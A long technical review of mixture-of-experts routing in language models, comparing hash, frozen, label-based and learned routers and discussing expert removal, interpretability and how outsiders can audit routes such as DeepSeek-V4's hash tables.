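Few studies appear to measure directly what individual experts learn under hash or frozen routing, and most compare perplexity or load instead. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude from the perplexities of their position hash and frozen router that experts learn useful representations even without learned routing. Those perplexities are weak evidence, because both models did worse than a dense one. Tests in *Geometric Routing* did erase or block individual experts, but they used models with learned routers.

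Perplexity provides indirect evidence that experts learn different functions. If all 64 experts in a hash layer learned the same function, the layer would be equivalent to a single feed-forward network and couldn't beat the compute-matched dense model. In Roller's experiments the hash layer did beat that model, so at least some of its experts must have learned different functions. The same reasoning applies to Fan and colleagues' frozen router, but not to their redrawn one, which did worse than the compute-matched dense model. These results don't show which functions the experts learned or how many experts are redundant.

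Before training starts, a hash layer fixes exactly which words each expert will receive, but an expert's words have no common meaning. Lasy and colleagues found that learned experts also have mixed roles, so one may handle both injuries and diodes. However, a learned router can send "diode" to one expert in a circuit diagram and to another elsewhere, while a hash table always sends it to the same expert.

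Frozen random routing probably falls between hash routing and learned routing. Because it groups similar hidden states, each expert should receive related words or related contexts. Unlike with a hash table, though, you can't list an expert's inputs in advance, because hidden states change during training.

Specialization may also develop in a different order under each method. In a hash layer, the assignment comes first and any difference in function has to develop from it. A learned router can instead build on differences that already exist between experts, as Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*. They analyse an idealized numerical problem whose inputs form hidden clusters, each with its own function to learn. The experts start with random weights, and some happen to suit one cluster slightly better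 than the other experts do. The router learns from these differences and sends each cluster to suitable experts, which go on to learn its function. A single network fails at the same problem because training examples from different clusters pull it in opposite directions. The proof assumes that the experts and router are trained in separate phases, unlike in a real language model, so it shows that learned routers can discover structure but not that they usually do.

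### How much of a learned route comes from the token

If token identity largely determined learned routes, replacing the router with a table would give up little. Lasy and colleagues provide the numbers to check this. They predicted the experts for each token from the ones that had most often processed the same token before, which amounts to a lookup table. They also made predictions from pairs of tokens and from sparse-autoencoder features of the hidden state. These are the F1 scores for gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers:

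| Layer | Current token | Previous and current token | Features of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

The model runs 4 of 32 experts, so predicting that every expert always runs would score about 0.22. Predictions from the current token alone score nearly as high as predictions from the features in layer 4, but less than half as high in layers 12 and 20. The features describe the hidden state poorly in layer 16, where a simpler method that also used the hidden state scored 0.559. In layer 11 of OLMoE, predictions from the token alone scored 0.564 and predictions from the features scored 0.740, so token identity matters more in some models than in others.

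Adding the previous token helps only a little, so most of the missing information must come from further back or from a combination of many words, and a token-ID table can't use either. This fits DeepSeek-V4's design, which has hash tables only in the first three layers, although these results don't cover layers that early.

The scores can't be converted directly into a loss of quality. A route may change with context without affecting the prediction, as happened with the easy tokens in Yoon's experiment. Dai and colleagues got slightly better results after replacing a learned router with a frozen table of token IDs, though their model had only three expert sublayers. A random hash table also discards any useful grouping of tokens that the learned router had found, and these scores don't measure that loss.

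A more direct test would replace the router in one layer of a trained model with its best token table and measure how much the loss rises. Repeating this for each layer would show where context affects the predictions as well as the routes. Training a new model with the same tables would show how much of that increase the experts could eliminate by adapting.

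## Experts assigned by language, domain or data owner

Label routing assigns each expert a category that people already understand, such as French text, court opinions or one company's documents, whereas a hash table assigns it an arbitrary list of words. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built an early language model of this kind in *DEMix Layers*, and much of the later work starts from it.

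### From a label to an expert

Gururangan's group collected 74 billion words of mostly English text from eight sources: news sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. The source of a text is its label. Eight experts, one per source, replace every feed-forward network in the model. Training has three steps:

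1. The software draws a sequence of text along with its label.
2. In every layer, all the tokens in the sequence go to the expert with that label.
3. The resulting update changes that expert and the parts that all sources share, which are the attention layers and the token embeddings.

When experts are assigned by domain, every word in a document goes to the same expert. The word "bank" goes to the legal expert in a court opinion and to the medical expert in a medical paper. Because each source supplies the same amount of training text, the experts' loads are even without a balance loss.

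When people use the model, the label may be missing, or the text may belong to several categories. DEMix then estimates a weight for each expert with Bayes' rule:

wⱼ = P(text so far | expert j) P(j) / Σᵢ P(text so far | expert i) P(i)

P(j) is the probability of label j before the model reads the text. Suppose the legal expert gives the text so far a probability of 0.006 and the medical expert gives it 0.002. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the model mixes the experts' outputs in those proportions. If the legal expert then gives each of the next ten tokens twice the probability that the medical expert does, the ratio of their weights grows from 3 to over 3,000. This method takes extra computation because the model has to run every expert to calculate the weights.

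The group compared DEMix with dense models that had the same training budget. These are the average perplexities on the eight sources, for the smallest and largest models:

| Model | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal amounts of each source | 19.9 | 13.6 |
| Dense, with the label as an extra first token | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, expert chosen by label | 18.4 | 13.8 |
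| DEMix, weighted mixture | 17.8 | 13.4 |

The parameter counts are for one expert per layer. Separate experts clearly helped the small model. In the large model, choosing the expert by label did slightly worse than the dense model, and the mixture only matched a dense model that receives the label as an ordinary token.

The averages hide large differences between sources. Compared with a dense model trained on the sources in their natural proportions, the large DEMix model lowered perplexity on reviews from 14.0 to 12.6 but raised it on Reddit from 28.4 to 30.6. Part of the Reddit result may come from the training mix, since that dense model was trained on much more Reddit text. But Reddit is also a poor category for assigning text to a single expert. When the model estimated domain labels for Reddit comments, it gave the Reddit expert a weight of only about 80%, and most of the rest went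 to the experts for web pages and news articles. Combining the experts with these weights lowered perplexity on Reddit to 28.1.

On eight new sources, such as tweets and computer code, even the best single expert for each source averaged 21.1 in the large model, compared with 17.0 for the mixture and 17.1 for the balanced dense model. A model with label routing therefore needs a way to combine experts when text falls outside its categories.

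### The cost of one choice per text

Fan and colleagues expected that an expert with only one language to learn would learn it faster. They sent each of their four Wikipedia languages to its own expert, and perplexity was 11.716. Their learned routers, again with four experts per layer, scored as follows:

| How often the router chooses | One active expert | Two active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Once per sequence, for all layers | 13.632 | 11.605 |
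| Once per sequence in each layer | 11.573 | 10.667 |
| Once per token in each layer | 10.188 | 9.907 |

Fan's group compared the language rule with the 11.605 in the top row and concluded that a model needs more possible routes. That comparison may understate how well the language rule works. If the rule runs one expert, as sending each language to its own expert suggests, the fairer comparison is with the learned router at 13.632, which it beat easily. Language may therefore be a good basis for a single choice of expert, but choosing only once is a poor way to use experts, since learned routing per token scored 10.188 even with one active expert.

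The routers that chose experts once per sequence in each layer did not separate the languages on their own, and Fan's group suggests that similar languages benefit when their concepts are learned together. Falke and colleagues' multilingual test is consistent with this, since routing by language alone performed worse than learned routing.

Muqeeth and colleagues added experts to two small pretrained models and tested tag routing in them. They fine-tuned a language model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and an image model on pictures of objects in six visual styles, such as sketches and paintings. On the pictures, tag routing beat every learned router that selected a single expert, but on GLUE it did worse than the best of those routers, which was trained by reinforcement learning.

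Permanently assigning each example to a random expert did far worse, with 66.9% accuracy on GLUE and 52.4% on images. Randomly assigning token IDs to experts at least narrows each expert's vocabulary, but random sets of whole examples are all much alike.

SMEAR, which Muqeeth's group proposes, averages the experts' parameters in proportions set by the router and runs the single averaged expert, so ordinary gradients can train the router. SMEAR beat tag routing by 2.7% on GLUE and 0.6% on images. Latent Skills, an older method that uses each example's tag but learns which experts each tag should use, came within 0.6% of SMEAR on GLUE and 0.1% on images. This suggests that tag routing did worse on GLUE mainly because it gave related tasks separate experts. The group had already found that one pair of tasks did better with a shared expert than with one each.

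Documents can also have fixed assignments without human labels. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DiPaCo*, a Google DeepMind paper, divided a network into two levels with 16 alternative modules each, which gives 256 possible paths. The first 32 tokens of a document determine its path:

1. A clustering algorithm divides the documents into groups by the features of their opening tokens, and each path trains on one group.
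2. The researchers run all the paths on a separate set of documents and record which path predicts each one best.
3. They train a classifier to predict the best path from the opening tokens, then use it to divide all the documents again for the rest of training.

Each path in DiPaCo has 150 million parameters. With one choice of path per document, perplexity was 12.39, or 12.22 when each path used its best version from training. Choosing a new path every 64 tokens in the finished model lowered perplexity to 11.38, about the same as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters (11.41). DiPaCo used far more training computation than the dense model, so the comparison doesn't show that its experts are efficient. The gain from choosing more often does agree with Fan's results. DiPaCo's routing is coarse, like label routing, but its groups come from a classifier and have no names, so it lacks label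 routing's main advantage, that people can tell what each expert is for.

The same experiments show a limit on how finely one can divide the text. Early in training, 256 completely separate paths scored 14.2, worse than 16 separate paths at 13.9, because they overfit their small shares of the data. A designer who replaces "medicine" with fifty medical specialties could have the same problem unless the experts share some parameters.

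### Using labels only during training

A label can also steer a learned router without replacing it. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, add a penalty to the prediction loss:

L = −(1/N) Σₓ ln p(x, eₓ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, eₓ is the expert assigned to token x's task, and p is the probability that the router gives that expert. A token's penalty is 1.39 if this probability is 0.25, and 0.11 if it is 0.9. After training, the router takes the hidden state as input, so it doesn't need the task label.

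They trained one-layer models on simple factual sentences, where each task was a relation, such as which country a place is in. The penalty had a weight of 0.2. Plots of the routes show most tasks going mainly to one expert with the penalty, and no clear pattern without it. For 20 tasks and seven experts, accuracy was 91.2% with the penalty, 89.6% without it and 90.1% with a balance loss instead. The penalty gave higher accuracy than the prediction loss alone in 14 of the 16 settings with more than one expert.

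This is weak evidence that steering does no harm in general. A model with just one expert got 86.3% to 88.8% right, so the test hardly needed multiple experts and couldn't reveal much harm from bad routing. Every setting also had more tasks than experts, so some experts had to handle several tasks.

The paper also proves that a one-layer model can give each task its own expert. In the construction, one attention head picks out the sentence pattern and another picks out the subject. The router uses only the pattern, and the chosen expert looks up the fact. An expert needs at most L × T + F neurons, where L is the maximum length of a pattern, T the number of patterns for the task and F the maximum number of facts. For five patterns of up to ten words and 200 facts, that is about 250 neurons. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a model, and the experts in the experiments had only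 ten neurons each.

### Training experts separately

An expert that trains on only one category of text doesn't have to train alongside the others. Gururangan's group added experts to a finished DEMix model by copying the most suitable existing expert and training the copy on new text, with everything else frozen. Adding eight experts lowered the large model's perplexity on the new sources from 17.0 to 12.5, and its average perplexity on the original sources stayed at 13.4.

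Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, made each expert a complete language model. In the seed phase, they trained one model on a mixture of text. They then copied it and trained each copy on a single source. The copies never exchanged parameters. The finished system combines their predictions using the same kind of weights as DEMix.

With 1.3 billion parameters per expert, this system averaged a perplexity of 14.6 over 16 sources, compared with 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for a dense model. When the copies trained on random shares of the same text, perplexity rose to 18.9, worse than the dense model. The improvement therefore depends on meaningful categories and not just on having more parameters. Combining predictions requires running several complete models. Averaging the copies' parameters into one model, with weights suited to the text, avoids this but loses part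 of the improvement. On the eight training sources, the averaged model scored 13.4, compared with 13.0 for the full system and 14.2 for the dense model.

*Branch-Train-Merge* divides text by source. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) applies the method to languages and reports further gains from training in rounds that follow language families, another sign that strict separation limits performance. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the separate models into an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. It keeps their feed-forward networks as experts, averages their attention layers, and trains the combined model with a token-level router. This final training requires all the data in one place, so organizations that can't share their data can't use it.

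### Experts that belong to data owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need to pool data. Their method works as follows:

1. A dense model with 7 billion parameters trains on public text, and every data owner receives a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward networks to make a second expert. The owner trains the duplicate and its router column on private data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
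3. The organizers collect the owners' experts and router columns and put them into one model.

In FlexOlmo, each data owner's column in the router starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of the owner's documents. Each new expert trains with the frozen public expert, so it learns to work with that expert and, indirectly, with the other owners' experts. The finished router uses the hidden state to choose experts for each token in each layer. The owner label therefore determines what data an expert trains on, but not which tokens it processes later. Maths text, for example, tends to activate the maths expert but can activate others too.

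Shi's group simulated the owners with text that they could obtain themselves. A test with public text and three owners, for maths, code and educational text, gave these average scores on 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without the coordinated training in step 2 | 38.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, half of the pooled data | 46.3 |
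| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training on public text | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, all of the pooled data | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart lowered the score by at least 3.7 points compared with the model in the last row, although that model also used about twice the training computation. Two-thirds of FlexOlmo's improvement over the public model came from maths and coding, which the public model could barely do. The paper's headline figure is a 41% relative improvement, but its average scores imply about 30% in this comparison and 24% for the full model with seven owners.

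Combining the experts also lowered scores in some of their specialties. The full model scored 48.5 in maths, compared with 53.1 for the model the maths expert's owner built alone. Coding fell from 21.0 to 17.2 and poetry from 67.5 to 62.2, while news writing rose from 77.7 to 80.7. The full model uses 20 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as the public model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of the experts with smaller, low-rank versions that owners can still train independently.

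Sharing an expert can reveal some of the data behind it. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. They found a near match for 1.6% of documents with a dense model trained on the maths data, 0.7% with FlexOlmo and 0.1% with a model that had never seen the data. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that the router column also exposes the average of the owner's private embeddings, and proposes mixing in public data to obscure it. This is somewhat overstated, because FlexOlmo trains the column further before the owner shares it.

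### Removing an expert

A data owner can leave FlexOlmo by removing their expert and its router column, without retraining the model. How much the model loses depends on what the shared layers learned.

Gururangan's group removed one expert at a time from the small DEMix model and measured perplexity on that expert's source. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for models retrained without the source, so removing the expert produced about 83% of the increase seen with retraining. For court opinions, perplexity rose from 8.9 to 20.9, compared with 22.7 for the retrained model. Most of what the model had learned about a source was apparently stored in that source's expert, but the group warns that removal doesn't guarantee forgetting, because the attention layers and embeddings were trained on every source.

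*Branch-Train-Merge* has no shared layers after the seed phase, but every copy inherits what the seed model learned. Li's group varied the seed text in small models and then removed the expert for each source:

| Seed text | Perplexity with all experts | Rise after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All eight sources | 17.2 | 9.4 |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 11.9 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 17.9 | 11.8 |
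| Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 13.6 |

When the seed text had less in common with the experts' sources, removing an expert erased more of what the system had learned from that expert's source, but the complete system predicted text less well. With JavaScript as the seed, it still predicted text better than the dense model, which scored 19.8. Li and colleagues say removal guarantees forgetting only if the seed text contained nothing from the removed source. Remaining sources that overlap with the removed one can also preserve some of its information.

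FlexOlmo's frozen attention layers never train on an owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing and changed little on other tasks, though they tested removal for only one of the seven owners. The optional router training has a small effect that remains after an expert is removed, because it uses public passages that resemble each owner's data and adjusts all the router columns together. A complete withdrawal would mean repeating that training without the passages that resemble the owner's data, or going back to the untuned router.

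Removing experts can also target knowledge that was not originally stored separately. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge from an existing model into added experts. In one setting, removing them lowered the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 81.8% to 62.9%, and the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 80.4% to 78.6%. The MMLU score fell only slightly, but much of the hazardous knowledge remained, since guessing on four-option questions would give a score of about 25%.

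Freezing the shared layers allows an owner's contribution to be withdrawn more completely, but it limits what owners can teach the model. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing fails in post-training, the later stage when a model learns skills such as following instructions and using software tools. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own task with frozen shared layers and 46.4 when they could change. The paper's method therefore lets each owner train the shared layers and averages the results, so deleting an expert does not remove its owner's contribution to that average.

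*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) discusses the same choice when experts are removed from a model with averaged layers. It recommends keeping the full average unless an owner needs perfect unlearning, which requires changing the average as well.

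## Whether fixed routing makes experts easier to interpret and audit

With fixed routing, people can know before training starts which inputs each expert will process, whether documents are assigned by a label such as "medical papers" or words are assigned by a hash table. Compared with learned routing, this may make a mixture-of-experts model easier to understand and easier for outsiders to check. The second claim has much better support.

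An expert is interpretable if you can predict what it does from a short description, including on text not used to write the description. The description should cover both when the expert runs and how it changes the model's predictions. A model is auditable in some respect if an outsider can use records and tests to check a claim about it. Neither property implies the other, since an outsider could confirm that expert 17 processed a certain word without knowing what it did with the word, and a company could understand its experts well but let nobody else examine them.

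### The argument in three premises

The case for fixed routing as an aid to interpretation needs three premises:

1. People know each expert's inputs before training.
2. Knowing an expert's inputs tells people what it does.
3. The experts' roles add up to an account of the model.

A random hash table might send "the", "quark" and "7" to the same expert. The table shows which token IDs reach that expert, but this only partly describes the expert's input. The expert computes with each token's hidden state, which also carries context and changes as training updates the layers below.

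The premise would be almost literally true for an expert placed before the first attention layer. Every "quark" would have the same hidden state there, apart from the effect of its position in the text, so a researcher could list the expert's complete behaviour, one output per word. But experts that low in the network barely helped in Dai and colleagues' tests. Higher experts are probably more useful because their inputs include context, which the table leaves out.

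A list of the words assigned to an expert also omits how often each one occurs. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, "7" makes up 0.05% and "quark" 0.0005%, an expert assigned all three processes "the" 10,000 times for every "quark". Almost all of its training examples are therefore "the".

A fixed routing table does, however, show exactly when an expert runs. The best descriptions of learned experts in gpt-oss-20b, from the RouterInterp method, predict this with an F1 score of 0.49, while a list of a hash expert's tokens would score 1. That list would reveal nothing about the expert's function, so the score measures only knowledge of routing. The list would also be long. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash's table assigns tokens evenly, each expert in a hash layer has about 3,000. Clark's rule, the token ID modulo the number of experts, is short and just as accurate, but the tokens it groups together share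 only a remainder.

### From inputs to functions

The second premise fails for the expert that receives "the", "quark" and "7", because experts that compute very different things could receive the same tokens. One might use separate neurons for each token, raising the probability of nouns after "the", of more digits after "7" and of physics terms after "quark". Another might add the same useful signal to all three. A third might contribute almost nothing, with other layers doing the processing instead. The table is the same in every case, so only tests of the trained expert can distinguish them.

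Hash routing treats a word with two senses, such as "bank", the same way in both, so the route identifies only the word, which a reader can already see in the text. When a learned router separates the senses, as in *Geometric Routing*, the route is evidence that earlier layers have already distinguished them.

Anyone can predict a hash route without running the model, so the route contains no information about what the model has computed. This complicates the case for fixed routing.

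The label on an expert reserved for medical text correctly describes the documents it receives, but not everything it learns. Medical papers are also full of "the", numbers, citations and ordinary grammar, and the expert has to learn all of these. Other experts will learn some medicine too, such as those reserved for Reddit comments and court opinions, because people discuss their symptoms on Reddit and courts hear malpractice cases.

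The word "expert" can be misleading. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training "domain-specific experts" for subjects such as mathematics and coding, but these are complete models. DeepSeek used them as teachers for one final model, and this procedure does not reserve any expert within a layer for mathematics.

### Where learned models keep medical knowledge

Learned routers don't produce a medical expert either, although they do produce medical neurons. A neuron here is one entry of an expert's intermediate vector. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for the neurons that matter most for medicine, mathematics, code, Chinese text and chat in six models with learned routing. They gave each neuron a score for each kind of text:

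I = √(Σₜ (g(t) a(t))²) × ‖w‖

Here g(t) is the expert's gate weight on token t, which is zero if the expert didn't run, and a(t) is the neuron's activation. The vector w is what the neuron adds to the expert's output when its activation is 1, and ‖w‖ is the length of that vector. A neuron scores highly if it often contributes a lot to the layer's output.

For each kind of text, the researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The researchers confirmed that the models rely on these neurons by removing the top ones for one kind of text.

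The neurons exclusive to one kind of text are spread over many experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer had significantly more than their share of these neurons for a typical kind of text, and together they held 83% of them. Each of those experts also served other kinds of text. Someone looking for "the medical expert" would therefore find about twenty candidates per layer.

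Exclusive neurons were also a minority, making up 28% to 40% of the top neurons for each kind of text across the six models. These figures probably exaggerate how much different subjects share, because the study counted free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject as separate kinds. A neuron that serves both kinds of medical text, and nothing else, doesn't count as exclusive to either. The format matters a good deal, since the top neurons for the two formats of one subject overlapped by only 35% on average.

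These results fit both sides of the dispute over whether experts specialize by topic. Routing favours certain experts for certain subjects, but the size of the effect varies between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts with extra neurons for one kind of text received a share of that text's tokens 26 percentage points higher than their share of other tokens. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model, the difference was less than four points, which could easily go unnoticed in a count of tokens per expert. Lasy and colleagues saw little sign of subject experts in their own models, where the tokens sent to each expert came from nearly the same mix of sources as the Pile as a whole.

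### Whether the roles add up

Even with an accurate description of every expert, researchers would still need to explain attention and how later layers use the experts' outputs. Attention determines what the hidden state of "bank" contains by the time an expert receives it. A description such as "raises the probability of physics terms" may be accurate for an expert's direct effect on the output but wrong once a later layer transforms that effect.

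Experts may also be the wrong unit to interpret. Zhou's group tracked three families of open models through training and found that the ranking of experts by importance was fairly stable, while the ranking of neurons inside them kept changing. The median correlation of neuron rankings between consecutive pre-training checkpoints was between 0.84 and 0.94. A description of each expert's role could therefore stay the same while much of what produces that role changed.

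Pruning, which removes parts that a model can do without, gives a more practical comparison. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons in the experts of GLM-4.7-Flash, choosing them by their scores across all kinds of text. The pruned model averaged 2.9 points higher over eleven tasks than one pruned by removing whole experts. If experts were natural units with one role each, removing the least useful ones should have worked about as well. But choosing among neurons offers far more options, so it would probably have some advantage even if experts had fairly clear roles.

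Fixed routing could make the third premise more plausible only by making experts more self-contained. A table of token IDs doesn't do that, but training experts separately with frozen shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, does to some extent.

### Cleaner experiments

Someone who favours fixed routing can make a better argument without the last two premises. Knowing which inputs go to each expert makes experiments on experts cleaner, even if it may not explain what an expert does.

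Take the sentence "the river bank flooded" and the earlier hash rule, which sends the four words to experts 0, 1, 2 and 3. A researcher removes expert 2 from one layer by setting its output to zero. The effect then spreads as follows:

1. In that layer, only the hidden state of "bank" changes. The other three words use other experts, so their hidden states stay exactly the same.
2. In the next layer, attention at "flooded" takes in the altered hidden state of "bank". Suppose the removal changed it by (0.4, −0.2) and attention gives "bank" a weight of 0.5. If attention simply copies hidden states and its weights stay the same, "flooded" changes by (0.2, −0.1).
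3. The experts in that layer now receive a different input for "flooded", and their outputs change too.
4. Later layers carry the effect to any words that follow. "The" and "river" never change, because attention only looks back.

A learned router has the first property too, once the researcher has run the model and recorded which tokens the expert received. The two kinds of routing differ in the third step. Suppose the next layer has a learned router that scores "flooded" at 0.50 for expert 3 and 0.45 for expert 1, and its columns for those experts are (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The change of (0.2, −0.1) lowers the first score to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.55, so "flooded" switches to expert 1, whereas a hash table would keep sending it to expert 3. With the learned router, any change in the prediction therefore combines the effects of one expert's missing output and the switch to a different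 expert in the next layer.

Researchers can prevent the switch in a model with learned routing by saving the original routes and forcing the model to reuse them. The model then runs on routes its own router wouldn't have chosen, which is acceptable for many purposes. Without this control, it is hard to tell what caused a change in the output. When Zhu slightly altered how DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds up the experts' outputs, both the later routes and the text could change. Because the study didn't hold the routes fixed, its results don't show how much of the effect came from rerouting.

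Hash tables in every layer would automatically keep the routes in later layers fixed when an expert is removed. In DeepSeek-V4, removing an expert from the first layer leaves the routes in the second and third layers unchanged, but routes can change in all 40 of the later layers with learned routing in V4-Flash.

A randomly filled table has a further advantage, which I think is underrated.

When a fixed table assigns words to experts at random, the words in one expert don't differ systematically from those in another. If words that share an expert interfere with one another more than other words do, the sharing must be the cause. A learned router groups words by similarity, which could explain the interference just as well. A researcher could also choose the table, pairing "quark" with "the" in one model and with "lepton" in another, then compare how the two models handle physics. Roller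 and colleagues compared whole tables in this way, but they measured only perplexity.

### Learned routers designed for interpretation

A competing line of research keeps learned routing but redesigns the experts, aiming to make each expert's function easy to describe briefly. This directly addresses the second premise.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives each layer 262,144 experts, each made by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. The number of parameters therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts. MultiHash also gets many combinations from few parts, but Monet's router learns which combinations to use. With so many experts, each can have a narrow role. Park's group removed experts associated with particular academic subjects, programming languages or toxic text, and reported that the models' general performance held up.

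MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), aims to make the individual neurons inside the experts interpretable. It is designed to keep most of them at zero on any given token and to route tokens to the experts with the fewest active neurons. A rarely active neuron is more likely to respond to one recognizable thing. The researchers tested the design on ordinary text and on chess, where they could compare each neuron's activity with known facts about the board. MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2, and by the researchers' measures its neurons were easier to interpret than the features of sparse autoencoders.

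Small experts don't necessarily have clear roles, since even the single-neuron experts in *Geometric Routing* mostly had mixed ones. But the erasure tests in that work provide evidence of function that a hash table can't supply.

The two approaches are partly compatible. Keeping most neurons at zero doesn't require a learned router, so a designer could build a hash layer from experts with this property. It would then be known which tokens go to each expert, and the neurons would be more readable. The loss in quality is uncertain, because Ternovtsii and Bilak's untrained routers did worse than a dense model when the experts were very small.

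### What an auditor can check

The case for fixed routing is stronger in auditing, where the goal is to let an outsider confirm a claim without having to trust the company.

| Claim | Hash layer | Layer with a learned router |
|---|---|---|
| These experts ran on this token | Text, tokenizer and table | Text, tokenizer, model weights, a run of the model and matching arithmetic |
| This expert had this gate weight | In DeepSeek-V4, the same as for a learned router | Weights, a run of the model and matching arithmetic |
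| This expert trained on these tokens | Training text and table | Training text and a log of routes, or the model at every training step |
| The company's service uses this model | Access to the service | Access to the service |
| The model is safe, or an expert lacks certain knowledge | Routes can't show this | Routes can't show this |

The third row may be the most valuable to an auditor. A hash table never changes, so an auditor can use it to determine which words each expert received throughout training. A learned router's assignments change during training, and DeepSeek-V4 trained on over 30 trillion tokens, so their history is practically impossible to recover unless the company recorded it.

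Matching the arithmetic is also an obstacle. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A small difference like this can send a token to another expert when two scores are nearly tied.

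Zhu tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which runs six routed experts per token, so their outputs can be added in 720 different orders. The experiment varied only the order and precision of the addition. At one point in the fifth numbered layer, with one of the reduced-precision methods, the 720 orders produced ten different continuations of a prompt. With another method, the 720 orders for the Chinese prompt "a friend called yesterday" reduced to 360 distinct cases. The continuation described layoffs in 202 of them, hiring in 113 and something else in 45.

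Zhu then varied the order in every layer, running 192 trials for each of four methods of addition. Three methods changed the routes in all 192 trials. The fourth, which matched the original software's precision more closely, never changed the routes or the text. Zhu made these changes deliberately, and the study doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. But the results show that an auditor who had the right weights but used different software could compute routes that differ from the company's. The auditor then couldn't tell from the routes alone whether the company had given a false account or the two computers had rounded differently.

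Companies can reduce the problem with software like that described in *DeepSeek-V4*, which gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use, regardless of which other texts the computer processes at the same time. An auditor would need that software, or an equivalent, to check the learned layers, but could use a spreadsheet to check which experts the hash layers select.

There is a proof that a model's outputs don't reveal its routes, so access to its answers can't replace access to its weights. Matching text doesn't guarantee matching routes either. Zhu found that two runs can produce the same words for a while even though their internal states differ, before their text diverges.

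### What a correct route leaves open

Confirming a route shows very little about how a model behaves. "The nurse warned the patient" and "the patient warned the nurse" contain the same words, so a hash layer uses the same experts equally often for both, ignoring capitalization, even though one sentence could be true and the other false. Similarly, a dangerous request can consist entirely of common words and take routes that thousands of harmless requests also take. A learned route may reflect more of the context, but nobody has a list of safe and unsafe routes to check it against.

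The table can't show what knowledge an expert lacks either. Suppose it sends "charge" to expert 5 but never "quark". In "the quark has a charge", attention carries information about "quark" forward to "charge", so expert 5 can learn facts about quarks without ever receiving the word. To check whether a model lacks some knowledge, an auditor has to test the model's behaviour, and even then, failing to elicit the knowledge doesn't prove it is absent.

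A company may also serve a different model from the one it published. An altered copy called *DeepSeek V4 Flash 4E* runs four experts per token instead of six. Its makers kept the first four columns of the hash table, deleted the other two, and did no further training. They found no notable loss of accuracy, and they report gains on many reasoning tasks. In each hash layer, the official table would list two experts per token that this copy does not run.

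The deletion is cruder in the hash layers than in the others. A learned router that selects four experts keeps the four with the highest scores. In a hash layer, FlashInfer's formula computes the gate weights from the current scores and doesn't rank the columns by importance, so the two deleted experts could be the two with the highest weights on a given token.

### Where DeepSeek-V4's table came from

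DeepSeek-V4 is a good test of these distinctions because its hash tables are public, without a public record of how they were made. The released files contain one table for each of the three hash layers, named tid2eid, short for "token ID to expert ID". Each table assigns six experts to each of about 128,000 tokens, so it has roughly 770,000 entries.

The table entries are whole numbers, so copies are easy to compare. An NVIDIA guide also titled *DeepSeek-V4* describes a test in which software loaded the model and saved it in another number format. All three tables matched the originals exactly. An outsider can therefore check any token's route and whether someone has altered the table.

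DeepSeek's report doesn't let readers check how the table was made, because it doesn't specify the predefined hash function. In *fix*, the GitCode proposal for filling the table of a new model, the developer 丁子叉 states that there is no public recipe for real training. The proposal also calls DeepSeek's table "pre-trained", which seems to conflict with a predefined function but may only mean that the table comes with the trained model.

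The Chinese blog Scientific Spaces took up the question in May 2026. According to traeai's listing of the post, *How is the tid2eid in DeepSeek V4 Generated?*, it discusses how the table was generated and what the move to hash routing means for load balance. Such an analysis can narrow down the possible methods, but only DeepSeek can document the one it used.

The table itself allows several tests:

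- If an arithmetic rule produced it, the same rule should reproduce every entry from the token IDs.
- If someone balanced it by word frequency, as Roller and colleagues did, the loads on suitable text should be more even than chance would make them.
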